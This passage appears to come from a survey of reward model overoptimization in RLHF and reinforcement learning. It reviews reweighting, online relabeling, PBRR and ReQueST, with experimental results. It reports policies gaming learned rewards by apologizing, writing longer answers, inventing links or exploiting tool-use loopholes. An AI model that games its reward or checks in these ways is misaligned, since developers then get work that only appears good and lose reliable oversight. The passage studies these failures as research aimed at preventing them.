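Ackermann and colleagues first tried raw weights on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward network with only four hidden units. Ordinary training raised the true reward, then lowered it. With the correction, the policy nearly reached the best possible reward in three rounds. This is good evidence that the idea works when the network is too simple and the data cover the relevant region.

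For language models, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labeled about 278,000 pairs. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's response to a reference response. The last column is for three rounds of policy training, with the reward model retrained between rounds.

| Task and policy | Base policy | DPO | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
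| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method did better in every comparison, by a wide margin for summaries and a narrow one for chat. It also worked when a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, supplied the labels and judged the results; the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a test with the smallest Pythia model, a fifth round added only half a point over the fourth. The method increased run time modestly, from 549 to 653 minutes.

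It is much less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a single-seed comparison on summaries, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. So about two-thirds of the improvement after three rounds came without changing the reward model, and the rest is not much larger than the variation between seeds in the main experiment. Simply weakening the original KL penalty did not match the full method.

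Raising the flattening power from 0.001 to 0.03 makes the weights much less equal, but win rates stayed between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend. The ablations also don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights. Retraining alone might help if it changed the model's random errors, because a policy that had learned to exploit the old errors would face new ones, as it would if training switched between members of an ensemble.

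### Responses with no comparison to reweight

In the earlier three-response example, suppose the policy has drifted until it gives the good response B and the overrated response C equally often. A comparison between B and C then has a weight of about 630 and would sharply lower C's score if the judge chose B. The base policy gave C only once in a thousand responses, though, so a set of 1,000 comparisons has a 45% chance of including no comparison between B and C. Comparisons between A and C also show that C is bad, but they get a weight of zero because the policy no longer gives A.

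Language models give every possible response a nonzero probability, so the weights are always defined. This helps little with a finite dataset, because responses that were never sampled have no comparisons to reweight.

Calculating the weights also requires the base policy's probability for every response in the data. Many preference datasets mix responses from several models, some of which the developer may not have. An earlier method for DPO, weighted preference optimization, uses only the current policy's probability. Ackermann and colleagues show that this adjustment is correct only if the base policy gave every response the same probability, though the method still beat ordinary DPO on most of their summarization tests.

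Reweighting the old comparisons can correct a mistake that every member of an ensemble shares, if the comparisons contain the right answer and the networks missed it because they were too simple to fit all the data. It can't correct a bias in the labels. If judges favored confident errors, reweighting would give those judgments more weight as the policy produced more such errors.

### Reading the policy's internal states

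Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model extra input from the policy. The policy's last layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in a response. A small added module combines these hidden states with the reward model's own features, and the hidden states' influence grows during training.

The policy writes four or eight responses to each prompt, depending on the task, and the reward model scores them. After each policy update, the reward model is trained to prefer the response it scored highest to the one it scored lowest. A second term in the loss spreads out the scores of the responses to each prompt. Only the added module and the final scoring layer change, so the extra computation is small.

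Adapting the reward model during training raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 30.2% with a frozen reward model to 38.2%. On summaries, a smaller policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the chat win rate to 26.4%, so they seem to carry useful information.

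No judge checks the new labels. In one failure the paper illustrates, a reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. If one response in a group apologized and therefore scored highest, this method would label it the winner and strengthen the mistake. When Huang and colleagues retrained only the scoring layer on the reward model's own rankings, without hidden states, the win rate on summaries fell from 75.3% to 66.9%.

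The policy's hidden states could in principle help identify exploits. The researchers sorted responses by hand into exploits and normal answers, and found that the average similarity between hidden states was 0.67 among exploits, 0.75 among normal answers and only 0.45 between the two groups. So the hidden states separate the groups, but a person had to decide which group was bad. The paper's theorem doesn't remove the need for that decision. It compares two upper limits on the reward model's error, and the limit is lower with hidden states only if the combined features already resemble those of truly preferred responses.

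### Making new outputs resemble old ones

Domain adaptation uses unlabeled examples of the new behavior. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) adds a second network, the critic, which learns to tell old responses from new ones using the reward model's internal features. Training changes these features so that the critic can't tell the responses apart, while the reward model keeps learning from the old comparisons. The hope is that the features that distinguish good old responses from bad ones will do the same for new responses.

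Adding unlabeled data worked moderately well for adapting a reward model from one fixed dataset to another. A reward model trained on English labels and unlabeled text in Korean, Thai or Chinese averaged 66.1% accuracy in those languages, up from 62.1% without the unlabeled text. When only ten examples of safe and unsafe answers were labeled, adding unlabeled examples raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%.

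Wu and Choudhury then adapted a reward model to a changing policy. The prompts included harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and the true reward was whether the policy correctly complied or refused. After each of 20 passes through the prompts, they sampled new responses and adapted the reward model to them. Averaged over three seeds, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than one trained with a frozen reward model. However, the experiment used only 227 training prompts, and choosing whether to refuse is a much narrower task than writing a good answer.

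Unlabeled responses from the current policy give the reward model new information about what those responses look like, but not about which are good. Wu and Choudhury prove that the reward model's error on the new responses is at most its error on the old ones plus a multiple of the distance between the two distributions. That distance is between the responses themselves, so training the reward model can't change it. Training instead reduces the distance between the responses' features, which helps only if responses with similar features deserve similar rewards.

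Matching the features of old and new responses is especially risky when the policy's quality has changed. Suppose half the old responses were good, but an exploit has made 90% of the new ones bad. If the two sets of features match exactly, half the new responses must look like good old ones, so at least 40% of all new responses are bad but look good. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a similar failure in a task of picking the odd item out of a list. A reward model trained on lists of fruit with one vegetable could learn to choose whatever isn't a fruit. Given unlabeled lists of vegetables with one fruit, it could match fruits to vegetables and keep the wrong rule.

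### Letting the policy label data for the reward model

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) get new labels by assuming that training improved the policy. They rank the policy's responses with the reward model and train the policy on those rankings with DPO. Then they pair each new response with the old policy's response to the same prompt, label the new one as better, and retrain the reward model on these pairs along with some of its own earlier rankings. They use the improved reward model to train the policy again.

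An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy reached a length-adjusted win rate of 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2 after two rounds. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, despite using more prompts to train the policy. The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, almost entirely from better reasoning scores. The reward model also helped to train a different policy, Mistral 7B, so it had not merely adapted to one model.

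To remove bad labels, Shi and colleagues discard a pair if the old reward model scores the new response below the old one by more than one standard deviation of its scores. They keep pairs where the old reward model only mildly prefers the old response, so the method can correct that model's small errors.

But it makes large ones worse. In the three-response example, suppose the old policy is best-of-64 and the new one is best-of-1,000, which is worse because it gives C much more often. In 59% of pairs, the new response is C and the old one is B, so the method wrongly labels C the winner. In 2% of pairs the order is reversed, and only these pairs are labeled correctly. The filter would discard exactly these pairs, because the reward model scores B well below C. Shi and colleagues warn that too many rounds may cause overoptimization, but they use the old reward model to choose the best policy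 from each round, so they would not detect when the policies start getting worse.

Another method, reward learning on policy, has the policy answer each prompt ten times and groups the answers by meaning. It labels an answer from the largest group as better than one from any other group. These labels add information about which answers the policy gives consistently. Consistency may be a sign of quality until the policy settles on an exploit. Ackermann and colleagues tested their own implementation of the method, and it did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in three of four settings.

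### An agent that starts from scratch

Reweighting the old comparisons could help a new agent if some of them show unskilled behavior. In McKinney's HalfCheetah runs with the most sampler training, most clips showed good running. Giving the few clumsy clips more weight would make the reward model fit a new agent's early behavior more closely, but that fit would depend on a handful of comparisons. The weights would also be hard to calculate. The environment's transition probabilities cancel within a clip, but the chance of reaching the clip's first state differs between agents and is usually unknown.

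The methods that take signals from the policy seem less suitable. A randomly initialized network's hidden states contain no learned information about quality. Domain adaptation would tend to make flailing look like the competent running in the data. Treating later behavior as better is reasonable while the agent is improving, but in the three Atari games where new agents' scores collapsed, it would have taught the reward model to prefer the near misses.

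## Online relabeling: four rounds of new judgments

Instead of adapting a reward model without new human judgments, developers can pay for new ones as the policy changes. Online relabeling repeats four steps:

1. The current policy writes pairs of responses.
2. Judges choose the better response in each pair.
3. Developers retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
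4. They optimize a policy against the new reward model and go back to the first step.

The reward model normally stays fixed during the fourth step so that the policy has a stationary objective (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). Joint training in Atari used the same loop with 500 short rounds. Language model training usually uses far fewer, longer rounds.

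In the three-response example, pairs from the base policy rarely include the overrated response C. If the next batch comes from best-of-1,000 sampling, about 465 of 1,000 pairs compare C with the good response B. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry formula prefers B in about two-thirds of those, which is more than enough to push C's score well below B's.

But the new batch contains no examples of response A. If the developers discarded the old comparisons, the data would no longer constrain A's score, and the next policy might exploit an error in that score. The policy's responses also need to vary. If the policy always gave C, every pair would consist of two identical responses, and the judges' choices would contain no information.

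### Weekly updates at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic used this loop to train a chatbot. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The researchers first collected 44,000 comparisons of responses from a model not yet trained with reinforcement learning. They collected another 52,000 after adding best-of-n, usually with 16 draws.

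For about five weeks they then had the crowdworkers compare responses from newly trained policies, replaced the policies roughly once a week, and collected 22,000 more comparisons. In each round they added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they deployed several policies at once, from different rounds and points in training.

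Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained without the last batch. But the preferred chatbot had also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They used identical settings to train one policy with 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and another with about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy.

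This is good evidence that comparisons of better responses are more useful than an equal number of comparisons of ordinary ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the second dataset came from best-of-n. The researchers also suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better regardless of the updates. The loop didn't make the reward model fully reliable. The policies improved a lot during reinforcement learning, but the crowdworkers' ratings didn't match the reward model's predictions, and the researchers attribute a significant part of this mismatch to distribution shift.

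Meta used a similar weekly schedule for its Llama 2 models. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how overoptimization changes from round to round, which neither of the projects above did. It used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters as the judge. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

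In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model chose the better answer. The researchers trained a new reward model on these comparisons, always starting from the same pretrained network, and then ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a very weak KL penalty. Every 300 steps, they measured the policy's gold score on 2,000 new instructions. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds for every combination of methods except one, which had four.

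They varied what carried over from one round to the next:

| Carried over | Options tested | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest only, all, or a fixed-size sample from every round | All |
| Reward models | Latest only, mean or minimum of all scores, or averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Policy | Latest policy, a blend with its own starting point, or the base policy | Base policy |

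In the first round, the gold score fell sharply once the policy's KL divergence from the base policy exceeded about 200 nats, and eventually dropped below zero. By the fourth round, policies whose training restarted from the base policy kept positive gold scores even at high KL divergences, whichever comparisons the researchers had kept.

The source of the comparisons clearly mattered. A reward model trained only on the latest comparisons had 1,000 of them in the fourth round, as in the first, yet the policy trained on it no longer collapsed. More data can't explain that improvement, so it must come from labeling the responses of later policies. This was the combination with only four seeds, but the version with a fixed-size sample, which also held the number of comparisons constant, improved too.

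Keeping every comparison worked even better, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and the advantage appeared by the second round. Much of it probably came from having more data, since the fourth reward model had 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. The fixed-size sample, which included old comparisons without increasing the total, did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. Ensuring that each instruction appeared exactly once in the sample helped only a little more.

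The first round may also have been unusually easy to improve on. Gao and colleagues found that their proxies did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A developer who began with 100,000 comparisons might see a milder collapse in the first round and gain less from the next three.

### Combining reward models from different rounds

Keeping all the comparisons makes each round of reward model training longer than the last. Wolf and colleagues therefore tried to preserve the old information by combining the scores or the weights of the reward models from every round.

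With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither averaging the models' scores nor averaging their weights clearly beat using the latest model alone. The first-round model learned only from the base policy's responses, so it can still overrate an exploit that later models have learned to reject, and it makes up a quarter of the average in the fourth round.

With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum both improved substantially and, by the fourth round, came close to the results from keeping all the comparisons. However, the effort this saves elsewhere is offset by the extra compute that policy training needs to run four reward models.

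### What four rounds left unrepaired

The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed in every round, but most methods improved little after the third. Gao and colleagues' formula for fresh labels, in which the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of stages, predicts a similar slowdown, with the second stage adding 0.69 units and the fourth 0.29. The match is loose because the formula describes one policy that continues from one stage to the next, while Wolf's most successful policies restarted each round.

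Some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every method. Average scores showed only part of the problem, so the researchers put the learned and gold scores on a common scale and compared their full distributions. The two distributions became more alike at first, as the policy approached the kind of responses in the latest comparisons, but moved apart again at high KL divergences. This happened in all four rounds, fastest in the first.

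The measure can miss errors because it doesn't match scores response by response. If the gold model gives three responses scores of 1, 2 and 3 and the reward model gives them 3, 2 and 1, the distributions are identical although the rankings are opposite. A growing difference between the distributions is still a sign of trouble, but a small one is only weak evidence that the reward model is accurate.

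More rounds might not fully solve the problem. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if retraining it on the behavior it produces would leave it unchanged. Repeated retraining provably reaches a stable model under certain conditions, including that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the responses. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition. In the three-response example, lowering C's score from 0.71 to 0.69 would switch a fully optimized policy from always giving C to always giving B.

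Stability wouldn't guarantee accuracy either. Once a policy always gives B, new pairs contain only B, so the reward model could go on underrating a better response indefinitely.

### Why restarting helps

Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse than those that restarted. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted improved with each round, even when they sampled old comparisons the same way.

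Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses that the policy produces. Suppose that, after exploiting a reward model, a policy almost always gives C and gives B once in 10,000 responses. The researchers collected 256 responses at a time, so B would appear about once in 39 batches, and a corrected reward model would rarely have a B response to reinforce. The base policy, by contrast, would give B about 100 times in the first batch.

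Restarting also returns the policy to responses that the reward model has data on. The first round's comparisons cover the base policy's behavior, and later rounds cover how earlier policies behaved at the end of their training. A policy that continues from the previous round starts its next 6,000 steps far from the base policy, and its KL penalty pulls it only toward that starting point.

Each restart discards what the previous policy learned. As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues averaged the previous policy's weights with its weights from the start of the round. These blended policies improved steadily on average, but the method couldn't recover runs that had overoptimized badly. It worked much better with the larger reward models, and the researchers think it might match or outperform restarting after more rounds.

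Each restart resembles a relearning test, and the round-to-round improvement is encouraging compared with the three failures in Atari. But the restarted policy could already write, and the first round of judgments had covered its starting behavior.

An agent with no good base policy could restart only from random weights. That would restore variety, but the agent would have to learn the whole task again. Four long rounds would also leave gaps in its reward model's training data. The first batch would show an untrained agent, and each later batch would show an agent at the end of a round. The stages in between, which every new agent must pass through, might not appear in any comparison. McKinney's explanation for the failures in HalfCheetah is similar.

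Shorter rounds would help fill that gap. They might also reduce the need for restarts, because judges could correct an exploit before it replaced all other behavior. The jointly trained Atari agents, whose rounds were much shorter, recovered from their exploits without restarting, although the tasks differ too much for a clean comparison. With only a few rounds, a developer would have to label intermediate stages deliberately.

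### Labor, delay and mistaken judges

Wolf's experiment needed only 4,000 judgments per run, all made by a model. A run of four rounds took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, plus 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. Human judgments are much slower to collect. Anthropic collected roughly 4,400 comparisons a week for its last batch, which was small next to the 96,000 helpfulness comparisons that came before it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, describes repeated relabeling as effective but expensive and time-consuming.

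Labels also arrive late. In Wolf's first round, the policy collapsed before the judge had seen any of its responses. If 1% of the final policy's responses contained an exploit, it would appear in about 20 of the next 1,000 pairs, which may be too few to correct it. More frequent rounds would shorten the delay, but on a fixed budget each round would include fewer new comparisons.

Relabeling also teaches the reward model the judges' preferences, including their mistakes, which is a harder problem. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts thoroughly, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. If a policy learned to invent links, the judges might well approve of them in another round. Wolf's simulated judge couldn't be fooled this way, so four rounds with human judges would probably repair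 less.

The question judges are asked can also leave part of the behavior unlabeled. To collect data on harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the chatbot and choose the more harmful response. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data had few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More labels of the same kind wouldn't have provided examples of better answers. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training the policy on more ordinary requests, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

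A judge who sees only one pair of replies can't detect some exploits. A bulleted list may be the better reply in that pair, but the judge can't know that half of the chatbot's replies are now lists.

Using a fixed model instead of people to judge new responses removes most of the labor, but the model can't learn from its mistakes on those responses. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a judge compared new pairs of stories from the policy throughout training, but nobody retrained the judge. One judge with 4 billion parameters, trained to reason before choosing, agreed with the gold model on 83% of a fixed set of pairs. The policy trained on its choices rose to 803 points on the gold model's Elo scale, then fell to 501 by step 460, even though the judge was comparing fresh stories. An untrained version of the judge agreed with the gold model only 60% of the time, but its policy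 scored 542 at the same step.

### Laboratory practice in 2025 and 2026

Published technical reports describe several answers to this problem, from full relabeling to avoiding learned rewards wherever possible. Meta's approach is the closest to the original loop. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks. For each version, annotators judged responses in recent conversations, and the developers trained new reward models before updating the chat model.

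The researchers tried to make each update large enough for progress but small enough to avoid overfitting. They also removed comparisons in which the two responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't rely on those features. Annotators always checked for needless refusals and for stock phrases that recurred across conversations. The other questions they answered changed as new failures appeared.

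Nie and colleagues tested eight versions on the public in seven-day experiments, and seven increased engagement. These experiments check the reward model against real behavior, which few studies do. However, they didn't include a version trained without fresh labels for comparison, so we can't tell how much the relabeling contributed. Engagement is also a questionable goal, since people may keep talking to a chatbot that flatters them.

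*MiniMax-M1* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, gives the clearest account of why preparation before training may not be enough. MiniMax's reward model favored long answers. The developers tried more varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the network, but these often failed to prevent the problem once reinforcement learning began. They therefore tracked answer length during training and recalibrated the reward model immediately if answers grew longer without getting better. The paper does not specify whether people supplied new judgments for the recalibration.

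Monitoring works best for a known fault that is easy to measure, and even then a correction can be misleading. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines a published correction for length bias that cut the correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation grew stronger in three of four reward models, with shorter answers now scoring higher. The correlation within a prompt is the one that affects a policy's behavior, because a policy chooses among answers to the same prompt.

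Other laboratories get fresh labels from programs or models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model that judges its own answers to open-ended questions against written criteria. During reinforcement learning, the developers kept updating this judge on the model's current answers to tasks that a program could check. The labels are cheap and up to date, but the method depends on practice with checkable answers also improving the judgment of essays and advice. *CineEvolve* (2026), a system for generating video, retrains its critic after each round on new storyboards diagnosed by a separate teacher model. It keeps the training pool at a fixed size. In Wolf's tests, a similar option did worse than keeping everything.

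In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) trained a reward model that writes a critique of two responses before choosing one. Existing models of this kind often chose correctly for bad reasons, so they also rewarded critiques that made the same main points as human critiques. Few datasets include human critiques, so they trained a second reward model to predict this match and kept updating it as the first one changed. A stored human critique can be compared with any number of new ones, so the second model can get new labels without further human work. This approach did about as well as using human critiques for all the data. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, where a good new answer may be nothing like a stored one.

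Not every developer updates the reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing public reward model and no new annotation. The policy generates new responses throughout training, but the reward model that scores them was trained on other data.

For mathematics, coding and logic, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used rules and test programs instead of neural reward models, because policies had exploited such models in large-scale training and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. It still needed learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, but used them for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training, after finding that more steps could lead to exploitation. This is a form of early stopping and does not repair the reward model.

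Automatic checks have no training data for a policy to leave, but a policy can still find gaps in them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models exploited loopholes in tool-use tasks. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which had mostly learned from example answers, and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model and trained only on rule-based rewards. The models' post-training also differed in other ways, and greater ability may explain part of the higher rate, since a more capable model can find more loopholes.

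## Choosing what to label when there is no good base policy

Wolf's policies did best when they restarted each round from a base policy that could already write. In many control tasks, the only policy available at the start is poor, so a KL penalty helps little. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, meaning a policy the developer already has. The proxy reward correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that the reference policy visits, but the correlation breaks down when an agent optimizes the proxy. The paper's experiments used reasonably good reference policies.

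*Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) drops that requirement. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts from a hand-written reward and corrects it with judgments of behavior. PBRR produced the repaired rewards mentioned earlier in connection with Atari.

### One round of repair

PBRR leaves the hand-written reward as it is and adds a learned correction, g:

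corrected reward = hand-written reward + g

A neural network computes a correction, g, for each step from the state, the action and the next state, and g is added to the hand-written reward. Any true reward can be written as this sum. If the hand-written reward is wrong about only a few steps, the network has much less to learn than a reward model trained from scratch.

In one of the four test tasks, an agent walks around a grid and should water every tomato. The hand-written reward also pays it for standing at a sprinkler, where the tomatoes look watered but aren't. The reference policy waters three tomatoes and ignores the rest. Each round has four steps:

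1. Train an agent on the current corrected reward. In the first round g is zero, so the agent goes to the sprinkler and stays there.
2. Record 19 episodes of the agent and 19 of the reference policy.
3. Have a judge compare every agent episode with every reference episode, which makes 19 × 19 = 361 comparisons.
4. Train a new correction network on all the comparisons collected so far.

This differs from the usual relabeling loop only in the second step, which always supplies something to compare the agent with. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested an earlier method that learns a correction from the agent's behavior alone. In the tomato grid, the agent passed a few tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler, and the judge preferred episodes in which it watered more of them. The correction raised the reward for those tomatoes, so the next agent stayed in the same part of the grid. No agent went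 to the tomatoes at the other end, so the judge never saw an episode that included them.

### Why the correction lowers scores

The loss for training g has three parts:

loss = usual preference loss

+ λ × average of [g(first episode)² + g(second episode)²], over pairs that the hand-written reward ranks correctly

+ λ × average of g(preferred episode)², over pairs that it ranks wrongly

The first part makes the corrected reward agree with the judge, and the second discourages changes where the hand-written reward already agrees. The third part determines which episode's reward to change when changing either one would satisfy the comparison. Suppose the hand-written reward gives a sprinkler episode 10 points and a reference episode 3, but the judge prefers the reference episode. Raising the reference episode's reward by 8 points would fit this judgment as well as lowering the sprinkler episode's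 reward by 8. But raising the reference episode's reward would add 64λ to the third part, while lowering the sprinkler episode's would add nothing.

The researchers chose this rule because they expect hand-written rewards to err mostly by being too generous. The rule also keeps the agent from just copying the reference policy. In the three-response example, suppose the reference policy always gives A, which is worth 0.5. The first agent gives the overrated response C, and the judge prefers A. If training lowers C's score below A's, B has the highest score, and the next agent gives B, the best response. If training instead raises A's score above C's, the next agent gives A, and every later comparison is between two identical responses. Something close to this happened in the tomato grid when the researchers used only the usual preference loss. The agent learned to visit the tomatoes that the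 reference policy visited and ignored the others.

PBRR can still stop too early. Suppose there is also a response D worth 0.9, which the hand-written reward scores at only 0.6. The second agent gives B, the judge prefers B to A, and the hand-written reward already ranks B above A. These comparisons would not raise D's score, so no agent would try D. The paper gives a similar example. It also gives a favorable one, in which PBRR finds the best of n actions after a single comparison, while comparing random pairs takes n/2 comparisons on average.

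To limit this problem, λ shrinks as correctly ranked pairs accumulate. A version of PBRR with a stronger theoretical guarantee also compares other pairs of policies when they would be much more informative. Finding those pairs is intractable in complex tasks, and the main experiments left this step out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the simpler version's agent is at least as good as the reference policy once the agent stops changing between rounds. The proof assumes error-free judgments, and the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

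### Four flawed rewards

The experiments used four simulated tasks in which optimizing the hand-written reward leads to bad behavior.

| Task | What the hand-written reward gets wrong | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates real governments' strategies | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of health | Imitates a few demonstrations by a simple controller | 1,521 |
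| Highway merging | Rewards average speed, so the agent's cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few demonstrations of ordinary driving | 361 |
| Tomato grid | Pays for standing at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

A program made the judgments, choosing between whole episodes (or thirds of episodes for insulin) with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the true reward.

The main competitor learned a reward from scratch with an ensemble of five networks. It collected judgments on the pairs for which the ensemble's predictions were least certain, and it could also use the reference policy's episodes. After two rounds, PBRR was far ahead in three tasks and about even in highway merging. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four. The researchers then ran nine seeds per task, and no alternative did significantly better than PBRR in any round after the first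 judgments.

Learning from scratch was also less stable. After about 1,800 comparisons in the tomato grid, the learned reward was high whenever the agent was at a tomato, even one it had already watered, so the agent stood at one tomato for the rest of the episode. The hand-written reward was wrong about the sprinkler, but it counted each tomato only once.

PBRR needs fewer comparisons than learning from scratch, but it still needs many. At the rate Anthropic collected comparisons for its last batch, one round of the pandemic task would take about ten days. The judge also provides less information than the totals suggest, because the 6,241 comparisons involve only 158 episodes. Scoring each episode once might take less work, if people could do it consistently.

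The quality of the reference policy mattered little. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a randomly initialized network, results were largely unchanged. They conclude that the reference policy matters for which states and actions it covers, not for how well it performs. The hand-written reward mattered much more. When they replaced it with a random network, PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato grid. PBRR can therefore work without a good policy, but it needs a reward that is at least roughly right. That is a reasonable requirement for highway traffic, where someone can write a reward based on speed and travel time, but such a reward is much harder to write for a chatbot's answers.

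### New agents on the repaired reward

To check whether the repaired rewards were fragile, the researchers ran a relearning test on the pandemic, insulin and highway tasks with new random seeds, training for far more steps than during repair.

The new agents did well in all three tasks, but training them for much longer eventually lowered the true reward in insulin dosing. Longer training raised the true reward further in the pandemic task and did no harm in highway merging. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as the agents used during repair.

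This advice is sensible, but it amounts to early stopping. The insulin reward still contained an error that an agent trained for longer could exploit, and nobody had judged that behavior because no agent had reached it during repair. A more efficient training algorithm might reach it within the recommended number of steps. The correction itself may cause such errors, since the loss keeps g small only on episodes the judge has seen.

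The new agents may also have started with the reference policy's weights, as each agent trained during repair did in these three tasks. If so, the test covered new seeds but not a new starting point. The tomato grid suggests that the starting point could matter a lot. Under the same hand-written reward, agents that started with random weights exploited the sprinkler, but an agent that started as the reference policy did not exploit it at all, so the agents there had to start with random weights.

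### Asking about behavior before it happens

With PBRR, a judge can reject an exploit only after some agent has carried it out. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that collects judgments earlier. ReQueST first learns from recorded behavior which states an episode can start in and what follows each action. It then uses this model of the environment to make up behavior for a person to label.

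The method looks for four kinds of behavior:

- Behavior on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most.
- Behavior with the highest predicted reward, which may include exploits.
- Behavior with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of dangerous states that an agent would rarely visit.
- Behavior as different as possible from anything already labeled.

For each kind, ReQueST searches for the behavior that maximizes

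usefulness + λ × log(probability under the environment model)

where usefulness is, for example, the predicted reward or the amount of disagreement. A large λ keeps the behavior realistic, while a small one allows strange but potentially informative cases. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward models train on the new labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied with what the reward models score highest and lowest. Only then does an agent act in the real environment.

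One experiment used a square map with a goal and a trap. The agent started in the lower left corner during training, far from the trap, and in the upper right corner during the test, with the trap between it and the goal. The first reward models were trained on only a few demonstrations, in which states farther up and to the right were better, and they extrapolated that pattern past the goal, so the first behaviors with the highest predicted reward were in the upper right corner. A simulated user labeled these behaviors neutral, which removed the error before any agent could exploit it.

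Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with labeling what the current agent did in the training environment, as Christiano and colleagues had done. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The agents trained on labels of actual behavior never completed the test and fell into the trap 75% of the time, because they had rarely seen it during training.

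The comparison favored ReQueST in a few ways. Its environment model had hand-written rules of movement, and its search could place the agent anywhere on the map. In a second experiment, which trained on images of the digits 5 to 9 and tested on 0 to 4, the model that generated new images had already seen all ten digits. When the test matched the training environment in these two tasks, ReQueST did no better than labeling actual behavior, and sometimes did worse, which makes sense because labels for situations that never come up are wasted.

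It is also unclear how much the search for high predicted reward contributed. In the map task, leaving it out did not hurt performance, and only the search for disagreement was necessary. In a car-racing game, the search for low predicted reward mattered most because it supplied examples of driving off the road.

### What the environment model costs

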